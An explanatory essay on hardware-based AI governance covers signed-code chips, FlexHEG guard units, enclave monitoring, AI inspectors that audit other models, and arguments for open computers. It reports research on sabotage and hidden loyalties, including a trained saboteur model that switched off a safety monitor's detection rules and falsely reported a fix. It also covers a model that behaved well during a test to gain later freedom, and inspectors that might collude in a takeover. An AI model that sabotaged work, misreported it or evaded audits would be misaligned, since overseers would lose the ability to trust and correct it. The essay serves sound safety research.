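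A soft pause could work by requiring every industrial AI chip to have a new signature from several independent bodies at regular intervals, perhaps once a week, to keep running. If the signature did not name a device, the signers could not favour one company by keeping its chips running while stopping another's. They also could not cut off a single dangerous user, so a shared signature would help against a small group only in an emergency serious enough to justify stopping everyone.

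### Lists of permitted models

A chip could check which model it is running as well as how much it computes. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested this to Canadian members of Parliament while discussing an international agreement to stop the race towards superintelligence. According to openparliament.ca, he said verification might include a "white list of types of AI systems" that chips may run, along with location tracking in case governments needed to recall the chips. He would rather stop making the chips and close the factories, because he thinks any technical verification would be more complicated and less robust.

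A chip can compute the digest of a file of weights and check whether it is on a signed list, but it can't determine from the file what type of system it contains or whether that system is dangerous. In practice, so, a list of permitted types would become a list of permitted files, with people testing each model before adding it. The weights of a 229-billion-parameter model occupy about 460 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a processor that hashes two gigabytes a second would compute the digest in about four minutes.

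Such a list would be strict, because any change to the weights produces a different digest. Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or compress it to run on cheaper chips, and they would need approval for every version. The authority could instead approve a model together with any small add-on that adjusts its behaviour. But add-ons can weaken a model's refusals, so a list that ignored them would approve models whose behaviour nobody had tested.

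### Weights that only approved chips can read

A developer could encrypt a model so that only approved chips can run it, instead of relying on each chip to reject unapproved models. The standard method is to encrypt the weights once with a secret key, then encrypt that key separately for each approved chip using the chip's public key. Only that chip can decrypt its copy of the secret key, because the private key needed to do so never leaves the chip. The developer would encrypt the secret key only for chips that had passed attestation.

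Encrypting a hosted model so that only approved chips can read it would protect it from theft, because someone who copied the file would have no chip that could decrypt it. It would also help against small groups that obtained a model from a thief or a disloyal employee. However, the approved chips could still run any other model. Encryption also comes too late for open-weight models, because people already have readable copies. To stop those models from running, every chip powerful enough to run them would need a list of permitted code.

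For future models, encryption could allow an option between hosting and open release. A developer could let anyone download the encrypted weights and run them on an approved chip in their own building, without sending questions to the developer. The chip would run the model only with its safeguards attached. Users would keep much of the privacy that draws people to open-weight models, but researchers would no longer be able to inspect or alter the weights, which much academic work on AI safety requires.

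### A guard beside the chip

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose combining many of these checks in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip, its memory and a smaller, secure processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt them. If anyone tried to open the case, the unit would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Whether the case would keep out a determined owner is a separate question from what the unit could enforce.

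The secure processor would be programmable, so it could enforce rules devised after it was made. The report's examples include limiting the total computation or amount of data in a training run, requiring a licence for computations of a certain size, and requiring standard safety tests during large training runs. The unit could also keep a model's weights encrypted outside the case, so the model could move between approved devices without appearing in readable form.

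Changing the rules would take signatures from a set number of authorised parties, such as five out of seven. The chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source, so that anyone could check for hidden functions, and they say the unit should never report anything without its owner's permission and review. It could work without a network connection. Because the checks happen inside the unit, a regulator would need to send out rules but would seldom need to collect information. This is FlexHEG's main advantage over surveillance, at least for rules that the unit can check by itself.

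One of the safeguards for owners would weaken the protection against small groups. Regulators might use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting any owner go back to a permanently approved set of basic rules. Their example of a basic rule, a maximum number of connected chips, would stop an owner from secretly assembling a giant training cluster. But if the maximum were eight or more, a small group could choose the basic rules and run any model it liked on a single eight-chip server. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop a university laboratory from using such a server freely.

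In theory, zero-knowledge proofs could supply some of the same guarantees through software alone. IFP considers them "egregiously expensive" for AI so far, because AI involves much more data than the blockchain systems that engineers have been improving them for. It also warns that without hardware security, there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring.

### Approving code and approving its use

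The gap in signed-code hardware is easiest to see if we write the output of an AI system as

y = P(w, x),

where P is the program, w the weights and x the input, including the user's question. Approving P alone approves very little, because the same program can run a harmless homework tutor or a model that somebody has trained to help with cyberattacks.

If the chip also requires a signature on w, it will run only known models. This is a considerable gain because testers can study a known model before approving it, though they can't study every use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible questions just 100 tokens long. Testers can try only a tiny sample and must hope that the model also refuses the harmful questions they never tried.

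Checking the input x as well would still leave difficult cases because a vaccine developer and an attacker might type the same question. The output can also leave the locked chip. If an approved model writes a program for breaking into computers, that program may run on an ordinary laptop, which the rules do not cover.

The problem also arises with signed programs, because many of them exist to run other programs. Graphics drivers and AI tools often produce the final machine code on the user's own computer, so nobody can sign that code in advance. The authority would have to sign the compiler, the software that produces the code, but an ordinary compiler accepts almost any program. Closing this gap would require a compiler that rejects forbidden programs or one that accepts only programs with their own signatures.

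| Layer | What the chip or its software must check | What stays possible without the check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The manufacturer's signature and a minimum version | Removing all the other rules | Very little, since AI chips already do it |
| Program | A signature on each program, including those that a compiler produces | Running any software | Delays whenever someone changes the code |
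| Weights | A digest on the permitted list | Running any model with an approved program | A new approval for every altered version |
| Add-ons and filters | A signature on the complete package | Removing the safeguards around an approved model | Less freedom to adapt models |
| Inputs and outputs | A filter or AI inspector, working during use | Misusing an approved model | Wrong refusals, extra computing and some loss of privacy |
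| Amount of computing | A licence and a limit on connected chips | Running approved programs on a forbidden scale | Paperwork and interruptions |

A permitted list covers the first three rows of the table, and a licence covers the last. Only the row on inputs and outputs deals with what a particular person asks an approved model to do, and there code signing can do little more than ensure that the filter is present. That could still be important, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model today can leave out its filter, and a chip that ran only the complete package would prevent this.

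Researchers would bear most of the burden. Someone developing a new training method may change a program and rerun it dozens of times a day, and every change alters the digest. If each approval took an hour, a day's work could take a week. One solution is to let registered developers sign their own code, as Apple does. Work could then continue at normal speed, and investigators could use the signature to trace a program to its registered developer, but the signature would not show that anyone had reviewed the program. The risk of being identified might deter a careless company, but it would do much less to deter someone who expected to die in the attack or had registered under a false identity.

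Another solution is to exempt small experiments. This makes sense if the danger lies in training a model, but not if it lies in using one, because eight chips are enough for that. The authority could lower the limit, but then researchers could not study large models without permission, and better compression would keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. I don't see a limit that would both leave researchers free and stop small groups from misusing AI.

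Ordinary users would notice little if the rules applied only to data-centre chips. People who use hosted models would send their questions as before, and the provider would deal with licences and signatures. The $1,000 rule would affect many more people, including anyone who writes their own programs for a good graphics card. Habryka accepts that signing would be "reasonably annoying" but doubts that it would make a large economic difference outside AI. That may be true for companies that run a few stable programs, but it is less convincing for scientists, who often write a program to answer one question and never use it again.

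### What exists and what is only a design

Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already has all the most important features his licensing scheme needs, although he could not tell how much secure memory was free. In 2024 he estimated that engineers could build a first version in about three months and a more robust one in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. A stronger version built into the hardware would take two to four years. These were rough estimates for an untested design.

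Nvidia has some experience restricting how customers use its chips, having limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than the mining limit, which had to recognise a particular kind of work, because a licence only turns a chip on or off. By the same reasoning, a list of permitted models would be harder to build than a licence, and a check for harmful use would be harder still.

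| Part of the proposal | State of development |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware, rollback protection and attestation | In use on AI chips |
| Signed apps | In use on phones and consoles |
| Enclaves that keep weights encrypted outside the chip | In use, mostly to protect customers' data |
| Offline licences | Detailed paper design by Petrie |
| Off-switches in the chip's own circuits | Paper design |
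| FlexHEG | Early prototype work, now apparently stalled |
| Lists of permitted models enforced by chips | A suggestion, with no detailed design in Krueger's testimony |
| Worldwide soft pause | A suggestion |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes off-switches in the form of security blocks made from standard circuit components. Manufacturers could therefore build them with existing processes, but only into new generations of chips.

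FlexHEG has been described in detail but not fully developed. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all their security requirements, and they expected the remaining research and development to take several years. They were confident that some version was feasible but not that it would be secure enough at an acceptable price. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG is still not ready and that nobody is actively working on it, because such hardware is expensive to develop and may not earn much. Some related work continues at the start-up Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection that owners can add to existing servers, and at Earendil, which is working on hardware that destroys itself if someone tampers with it.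 Other groups are trying to verify software with the enclaves that chips already have.

A firmware licence could arrive much sooner. Manufacturers could load it onto new chips before selling them, but owners would have to install it on chips already in use. Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty and governments make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. Those incentives would work well on a cloud company that buys chips every year, but less well on a small group that already had its eight chips and could do without a warranty.

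## The case for AI systems that inspect other AI systems

Before an authority can sign a program or a model, someone has to read the code, test the model and decide which uses to allow. Supporters of AI inspectors argue that people cannot do this often enough.

If 10,000 registered developers each changed a program 30 times a day, and every version needed an hour of expert review, the signing authority would need 37,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. A chat service with 10 million conversations a day would need about 21,000 more people to spend one minute on each. These figures are illustrative. Testing models raises the same problem of scale. When Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models through automated conversations, it explained that models could misbehave in far more ways than researchers can check by hand.

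AI inspectors also have an advantage over human inspectors in keeping secrets. A person who reads a company's code or a user's private conversation remembers it afterwards, but an operator can erase an AI inspector's working memory after it returns a verdict. This could allow inspection in cases where nobody would accept a human reader.

| Job | What the inspector receives | What it produces | How it is most likely to fail |
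|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code before signing | Source code, build instructions and the finished program | Approval, rejection or referral to a person | Missing a hidden function |
| Auditing a model | The weights or a way to question the model, and sometimes its training data | Test scores and a list of suspected flaws | Missing behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
| Watching use | Users' messages and the model's answers | Permission, a block or a referral | Confusing harmful requests with legitimate work |
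| Testing a rival's secret model | Encrypted weights from one party and encrypted tests from another | A bare verdict, such as pass or fail | Passing a dangerous model because the test was poor |

### Reviewing code before anyone signs it

An inspector reviewing an AI program would have to check that the program loads only approved weights, keeps any required filter attached, and cannot be used to run other programs. The inspector would read the source code that programmers write, but chips run a compiled version. A dishonest developer could therefore show the inspector one program and ask for a signature on another.

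*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a remedy called a reproducible build. The developer specifies every tool and component exactly, so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The authority could then compile the code the inspector read, and sign the result. Most software does not yet meet this standard, and AI companies often keep their source code secret, which makes it harder to meet.

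A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no inspector, however capable, can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a particular behaviour. An inspector will therefore sometimes have to return "undecided", and the authority must choose what to do in those cases. If it refuses to sign such programs, developers who want a signature will have to write programs that are easy to check.

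Petrie and colleagues make a similar point about FlexHEG, the proposed guard unit beside the AI chip. The unit could check a description of a workload before it starts and then confirm that the computation matches the description. But to automate this, a regulator would need to write rules that could analyse any future workload. It is easier to let the chip's owner arrange the work so that they can prove it complies. An AI inspector might supply some of the general judgement that fixed rules lack, though nobody has yet shown that it can do so against a skilled opponent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, as an unsolved problem, how to check a workload's code when its author may have disguised what it does.

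Researchers can measure how well an AI inspector performs. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested having AI systems write some honest software and some that contains a trojan, a concealed harmful function. Knowing which was which, the experimenters could try many detection methods and keep those that worked.

A high score in such an experiment would not be enough if attackers could keep trying. Even an inspector that catches 99% of malicious programs will probably let at least one through if someone submits 100 of them and the errors are independent. The authority would therefore need to know who submitted each program and count suspicious rejections against them.

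### Auditing a model

A model's auditors want to know what harm it could help someone do, and whether it has been given aims its users don't know about. Misuse by small groups mostly depends on the model's abilities. An inspector measures these by testing the model on tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, and scoring its answers.

Petrie and colleagues suggest enforcing such tests through hardware. When a training run had used a certain amount of computation, the chips would stop until the model had undergone an automated test. Training would continue if the results were reassuring; otherwise, the developer might face more tests or stricter security. Chips used for finished models would run those above a certain size only with a receipt showing that the model had passed. The chip could check this receipt without evaluating the model itself.

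Secret loyalties are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. A model with a secret loyalty appears to work normally while advancing the interests of a particular person or organisation. A few employees of an AI company could try to plant such a loyalty.

Researchers study this problem with auditing games, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced. One team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score the others. But each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the flaw too, and there are few expert auditors to recruit.

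Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the auditors' work to three AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The first agent played the same game as the human teams. It could talk to the flawed model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help researchers study what happens inside a model. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

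Four fully independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have done about as well if someone could always recognise the right answer, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43%. Running many copies of one inspector therefore seems to help much less than the same number of independent attempts would, either because the copies make similar mistakes or because the correct finding is hard to pick out. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new one.

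The other two agents were more successful. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the transcripts. A commenter on the results complained that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor work on research.

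Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them further to rarely disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, the agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

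With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to just over 50%. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer, while secret loyalties were among the hardest behaviours to find because models that had them mostly behaved normally. Interpretability tools helped less on average but sometimes made a large difference. In one group of models, a tool that reads a model's internal activity raised the success rate for finding a bias against AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

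A signing authority could not rely on results like these. The agent missed half the hidden behaviours even with ten guesses, and its success rate depended heavily on how the flaw had been trained in. All 56 models had a flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. In one test scenario, a saboteur asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing switched off the monitor's detection rules and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

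The researcher identified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. Random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 tries on average, but five models are a small sample. The automated auditor's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts omitted this evidence. Treutlein and colleagues also made the task easier by not training the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, as its title indicates, reports that loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances can escape audits that do not look inside the model.

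These experiments date from 2025 and early 2026. Newer inspectors would probably do better, but the models they have to inspect are improving too.

### Repairing a flaw after finding it

AI systems have had stronger results repairing models than finding what is wrong with them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported asking AI agents to fix ten known problems that public benchmarks already measured, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed new training methods and data, tested them, and used the scores to improve their next attempt.

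According to Anthropic, the agents found fixes for all ten problems without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen during their research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the "deception safety gap", compared with 20% for human researchers.

The agents in this experiment knew what was wrong from the start and could measure whether each change helped, so the experiment tested repair rather than detection. No benchmark exists for a secret loyalty that nobody suspects. The results mean that a failed audit need not lead to a ban, because developers might be able to fix a known flaw quickly and resubmit the model.

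### Watching use inside an enclave

Even a model that passes every audit can help the wrong person, so someone or something has to check how people use it. Providers of hosted models can already scan conversations on their own servers, but users have to trust them with the contents. Gloria Z, who wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and does not necessarily speak for it, proposes moving both the model and the monitoring into enclaves. The process would work roughly like this:

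1. The provider loads a fixed package into an enclave. It contains the program that runs the model, a safety classifier (an AI system that sorts messages into harmless and suspicious) and a logging program. The chip signs a statement of what it has loaded.
2. The user's app checks this statement against the published version of the package. Only then does it open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, where the provider's staff cannot read it.
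3. Every message passes through the classifier.
4. If the classifier flags a message, the package sends the relevant data to a second private AI system, which decides what to do under its own rules.
5. At regular intervals, the package adds a summary of its work, including how much computing it used, to a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

An outside auditor could run the same check as the user's app to confirm, without reading any conversations, that all of them had gone through the classifier. Gloria Z adds that the public could use the same method to verify that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance.

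Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar enclaves to offer private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the technical problems. But they are selling privacy, and their customers have not asked for a compulsory classifier.

The signed statement has to cover everything that affects the package's behaviour, including its settings. Otherwise an operator could run the approved program in a way the auditors never considered. The security firm Trail of Bits found that incomplete statements were a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's design.

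A more difficult problem is that the statement describes one package and not everything else the chip is doing. Gloria Z calculates that if the operator of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips hid 1% of its capacity, it could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, the threshold for strict controls in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. That 1% would be more than enough for a small group using a finished model, since a hundred chips would fill twelve eight-chip servers, each able to run a large model with no classifier. Auditors could compare the log with the data centre's power use and network traffic, or demand quick answers that a chip could give only if it had the declared model in its memory. Gloria Z knows of no settled design that would account for all the computing. Whether enclaves can resist tampering by their owners is a separate problem.

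The proposal also leaves open what the second AI system should do with a dangerous request. If it only blocks the request, nobody else learns what the user wrote, but the user can try again with an open-weight model. If it alerts the police, they may be able to stop an attack, but some innocent users will lose their privacy.

### Testing a secret model with a secret test

A developer may refuse to hand over its model's weights for inspection, especially to a rival country. The inspector may also want to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to give reassuring answers. A test for dangerous biological knowledge might contain information that its designers don't want to spread.

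Petrie and colleagues propose "mutually private evaluations" to protect both the developer and the evaluator. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only a particular FlexHEG unit can decrypt them. Before sending anything, both parties check the program that the unit will run. The program must run the test on the model and release only the result, which can be as simple as pass or fail.

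A pass-or-fail verdict reveals very little about a model, because it carries at most one bit of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits. The test is easier to expose than the weights, because a developer that could alter its model slightly and resubmit it as often as it liked could gradually work out what the test rewards. The evaluator would therefore have to limit the number of attempts.

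Secrecy also limits what each party can check. The developer cannot see whether the test is fair, and a hostile evaluator could write one that every foreign model fails. The evaluator cannot see whether the developer submitted the same model it plans to sell. The unit could solve the second problem by publishing a digest of the weights with the verdict, so that the authority could add that exact version to its list of permitted models. Fairness is harder to guarantee, though a neutral party could examine the test first.

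Baker and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified result needs separate analysis to show that it is relevant to the danger that worries policymakers. Their plan for international verification covers thousands of AI chips running for months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. It could therefore show that a large developer had tested its model properly, but it would not detect a small group running a copy on one server.

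### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Inspectors have the same difficulty with rare events as a surveillance system. Suppose they carry out a million reviews, of which ten involve something malicious. They catch 99% of the malicious cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the innocent ones. The probability that a flagged case is really malicious is then

(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9.9 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%.

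The inspectors raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching ten attacks. An authority that automatically punished everyone they flagged would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

A second, slower review changes this a great deal. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real attacks.

| Stage | Malicious cases still under suspicion | Innocent cases still under suspicion | Share that is malicious |
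|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the AI inspectors | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the second review | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |

If each second review takes two hours, the 1,010 flagged cases amount to about a year's work for one person. Reviewing every case this carefully would take about a thousand people. AI inspectors make careful human judgement practical by reducing the number of cases that need it.

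The second review cannot catch attacks that the inspectors missed, and it will wrongly clear a few that they caught. It also has to make different mistakes from the first review, because a second copy of the same inspector might flag the same innocent programs, and the thousand false alarms would remain.

A first-stage inspector should probably send people its most suspicious cases in full, not just an overall verdict. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

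The 99% figure is also optimistic for some of the jobs. Auditors who found only half of the planted behaviours would miss five of the ten malicious cases, and no second review would find them. False alarms also vary in how much harm they do. Wrongly flagging a program may delay a researcher by a day, and wrongly flagging a model may delay a product launch, but wrongly flagging a conversation may expose someone's private life to a stranger.

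### Inspectors that share the flaw

The most fundamental objection to AI inspection is that the inspectors may side with the systems they inspect. Shulman points out that many safety plans rely on one AI system to police others as instructed. If all of the systems would prefer to take control from humans, and they see a chance to act together, none will report another.

Shulman was discussing a takeover by AI systems, but inspection for human misuse could fail in a similar way even if no AI is plotting. Two inspectors that each miss 10% of malicious cases will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they have identical blind spots. Their errors are quite likely to overlap if both come from the same company or learned from similar data. Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, so a loyalty that someone planted in one generation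 might affect the inspection of the next.

An authority could reduce this risk by using inspectors from competing developers and secretly adding known bad cases to their work. It could also have people check a random sample of the cases the inspectors approved. None of this would help much against inspectors that could recognise the planted cases. The commenter on Anthropic's 2025 agents suggested a more direct experiment: have models with planted flaws audit copies of themselves. This would show whether sharing a flaw makes an auditor less likely to find or report it.

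Shulman also sees some reason for optimism in how hard it is to maintain a false story. A liar has to keep inventing details that fit together, while an honest person can just remember what happened. Researchers can put an AI system through an enormous number of situations and look for a single inconsistency. They can also practise on weaker systems, where a mistake would not be disastrous. This argument is more convincing for a generally hostile model than for one with a loyalty that matters only in a few rare situations, which has much less to hide.

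### Keeping pace with stronger models

Inspectors might also be honest but too weak to understand what they inspect. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has replied that the inspector doesn't have to fall behind. He imagines training one underlying model both to plan actions and to judge them. The planner and the inspector receive the same data, so the inspector can learn anything new that the planner learns about the world. Anyone who expects the planner to get ahead needs to explain why the same training would not improve the inspector.

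One possible explanation is that a planner uses knowledge that the supervisor does not apply when it answers questions, a problem Christiano has worked on. Another is that training could produce a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to think that inspectors can keep pace with the systems they inspect, provided they have full access to those systems and researchers can get the inspectors to use what they know.

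That condition often fails when the danger comes from a person. An inspector monitoring a conversation reads the same text as the model, but only the user knows how they intend to use the answer.

### Models that notice the test

An audit can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one transcript from the experiment with saboteurs, a model considered whether an unauthorised request was real or a trap, reasoned that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and refused. The auditors could see this motive in its written reasoning, but a model that left such calculations out would have looked well behaved. Treutlein and colleagues say that future work should test saboteurs that notice when they are under evaluation.

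More realistic tests would help. Interpretability tools might also help, because they examine what happens inside a model and so need not rely entirely on its answers. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, though, these tools helped mainly with the models that were easier to inspect.

Monitoring real use can catch misbehavior that audits miss. A model can behave perfectly throughout an audit, but it can only help with an actual attack in a real conversation, which an inspector may also be monitoring. This protection disappears when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own unrestricted chips.

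## The case for open computers and stronger defences

Defenders of open computers would leave those chips unrestricted. They argue that a lock strong enough to stop attackers gives somebody power over every honest owner, and that better defences would protect people without such a lock. Some also doubt that AI has made small groups much more dangerous.

### Control over one's own computer

The argument about power is older than modern AI. In 2002, Microsoft, Intel and several media companies were planning what they called "trusted computing". Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, renamed it "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* The movement holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run.

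Under the plan, each computer would contain an encryption and signature device whose keys the owner could not see. Programs would use the device to decide which other programs could run and which documents the owner could open. They would keep downloading new rules, and some functions would stop working if the owner refused the updates. Stallman feared that an employer could send an improper order in an email that later became unreadable, or that a government could block an essay it disliked on every computer. FlexHEG would also have hidden keys and compulsory updates.

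Stallman does not object to cryptography itself. GPG, an encryption program from his GNU Project, also uses keys and signatures, but the user holds the keys and can do anything with a message after decrypting it. Stallman's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* proposes a test that a computer passes only if its user can replace any software on it that someone else can replace. A signed-code AI chip would fail this test by design, because only the authority, not the owner, could change the rules.

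His warnings have only partly come true. In 2015 he added that the security chips in personal computers had failed to enforce copyright restrictions and were harmless for the time being. By 2022 a newer version of the chips supported remote attestation. Google was using attestation to check that phones ran an official version of Android, and some banking apps would not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This is much milder than erasing essays, but it shows how a security check can exclude people who have changed their own software for good reasons.

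### Refusing a single program

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk in Berlin, the science-fiction writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow extended the argument to any law against a particular program. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car. But nobody tries to stop bank robbers from getting away by redesigning wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works only for honest people. Doctorow thinks general-purpose computers are like wheels, because engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except those a regulator fears. The closest they can get is a complete computer with spyware on it.

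A computer that has to refuse even one program must check everything its owner tries to run, because the forbidden program could be renamed. The owner must not be able to turn this check off, or the rule would be voluntary. If the check relies on a secret key, the computer must hide the key from its owner. People will modify the program to get it past the check, so someone other than the owner must be able to update the description of what is forbidden.

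None of these powers is limited to the forbidden program. A government could use them to block a newspaper's app, and a criminal who gained control of them could spy on the owner from a part of the computer the owner can't inspect. Doctorow's examples show that such abuse is realistic. Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop people copying them, and the software made computers misreport which files and programs were present. A school district near Philadelphia gave pupils laptops with concealed monitoring software, which photographed them thousands of times, sometimes while they were undressed at home.

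Doctorow also expects laws to enforce secrecy about how the machines work. A government that relies on a lock has a reason to punish people who explain how it works, including researchers who have found a dangerous flaw in it.

His argument is weaker against a list of permitted programs than against a list of forbidden ones. A chip with a permitted list only has to compare digests, which requires no hidden software, and Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG's design to be public. The owner could no longer use the chip as a general-purpose computer, but a company that runs the same few programs every day might hardly notice. But two of the powers would remain, because the owner could not override the check and somebody else could change the list.

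In a later talk, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) distinguished two ways of using the same security chip. Under "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted signers and blocks software from anyone else. Under "certainty", the owner chooses whom to trust, and the chip reports who signed each piece of start-up software. Doctorow favours the second approach because people need to know whether anyone has altered the computers that drive their cars or sit in their ears.

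He admits that this leaves out people who use computers they don't own, and says he has no solution for them. Nearly everyone who uses AI chips is in that position. Giving owners complete control over data-centre chips would mostly benefit cloud companies and AI developers, and a person who types questions into a hosted model would gain little directly. The ownership argument is much stronger against Habryka's $1,000 rule, which would apply to graphics cards in people's homes.

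Doctorow concedes that aircraft and nuclear power stations are "a much trickier" case, because these industries already accept unannounced inspections and because official control of their firmware might not spread to the rest of life. Large AI data centres could plausibly be treated the same way, although he was not discussing them. He still rejects locked firmware for self-driving cars, because he expects dedicated attackers to defeat it and thinks a safe car should be designed to cope with other vehicles that misbehave.

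### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the worldwide soft pause, would apply much the same principle to society. His essay *d/acc* (2025) takes its name from "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and to choose ones that do not require a powerful central authority. He thinks these aims support each other because free societies do well when defence is easy, whereas people who are easily attacked may accept a protector who then never gives up power.

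Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies, but he doubts they will always be enough, so he turns to surveillance. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin replies that defenders should do more to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less to hunt attackers. He considers universal surveillance unworkable unless one power dominates the world, and warns that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack.

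This approach is a form of societal adaptation: it assumes that dangerous abilities will spread and tries to reduce the harm they do. These defences can work at any stage of an attack. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker who already had good instructions from an AI model.

Buterin's most detailed example is airborne disease. He guesses that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of four. Tests that quickly told people they were infected could cut it by a further factor of three, and modest improvements to people's immune defences by 1.5. Multiplied together, these factors give an eighteenfold reduction. A disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. In a population without immunity, each case of measles, one of the most contagious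 diseases known, causes roughly 15 new cases, so an eighteenfold reduction would be just enough to stop it.

The result depends on nearly everyone having all three protections:

| Protections in place | Total reduction | New cases per case, starting from 15 | New cases per case, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, everywhere | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All three, but clean air in only half of the places where people catch the disease | 7.2 times | 2.1 | 0.4 |
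| Clean air and better immunity, without rapid tests | 6 times | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean air only | 4 times | 3.8 | 0.8 |

A disease that starts at three, roughly like the first strain of Covid-19, would die out in every row, while one as contagious as measles would die out only in the first. The factors are Buterin's guesses, and multiplying them assumes they work independently. Partial defences could therefore stop many pandemics but might not stop a pathogen designed to spread unusually well.

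Early detection would help with unfamiliar pathogens. Standard PCR tests find only genetic sequences their designers already know, so *My response to AI 2027* recommends equipment that continuously sequences whatever is in the environment. With enough of these machines, a virus that spread quietly would probably set off an alarm before it reached most of the world.

In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. An attacker with exclusive access to an AI that is extremely good at finding bugs would find many flaws, but developers with the same AI could find and fix them before releasing their software. He expects bugs to persist in unimportant programs, and wherever people's intentions are hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

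Developers have the advantage of going first, but Buterin's evidence for the trend is thin. It comes from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI tool compile, and it assumes the best available security techniques. Many hospitals and water companies use old software, and a flaw that a developer fixed last year still helps an attacker if the operator never installed the fix. To give operators a reason to act, *d/acc* suggests making them liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Against small groups, this should work better than making the attackers liable, since a hospital or power company can pay damages and wants to keep operating.

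Defences are also useful if the danger from AI turns out to be small. Clean air reduces ordinary flu and secure software stops ordinary thieves, while a lock on AI chips does neither.

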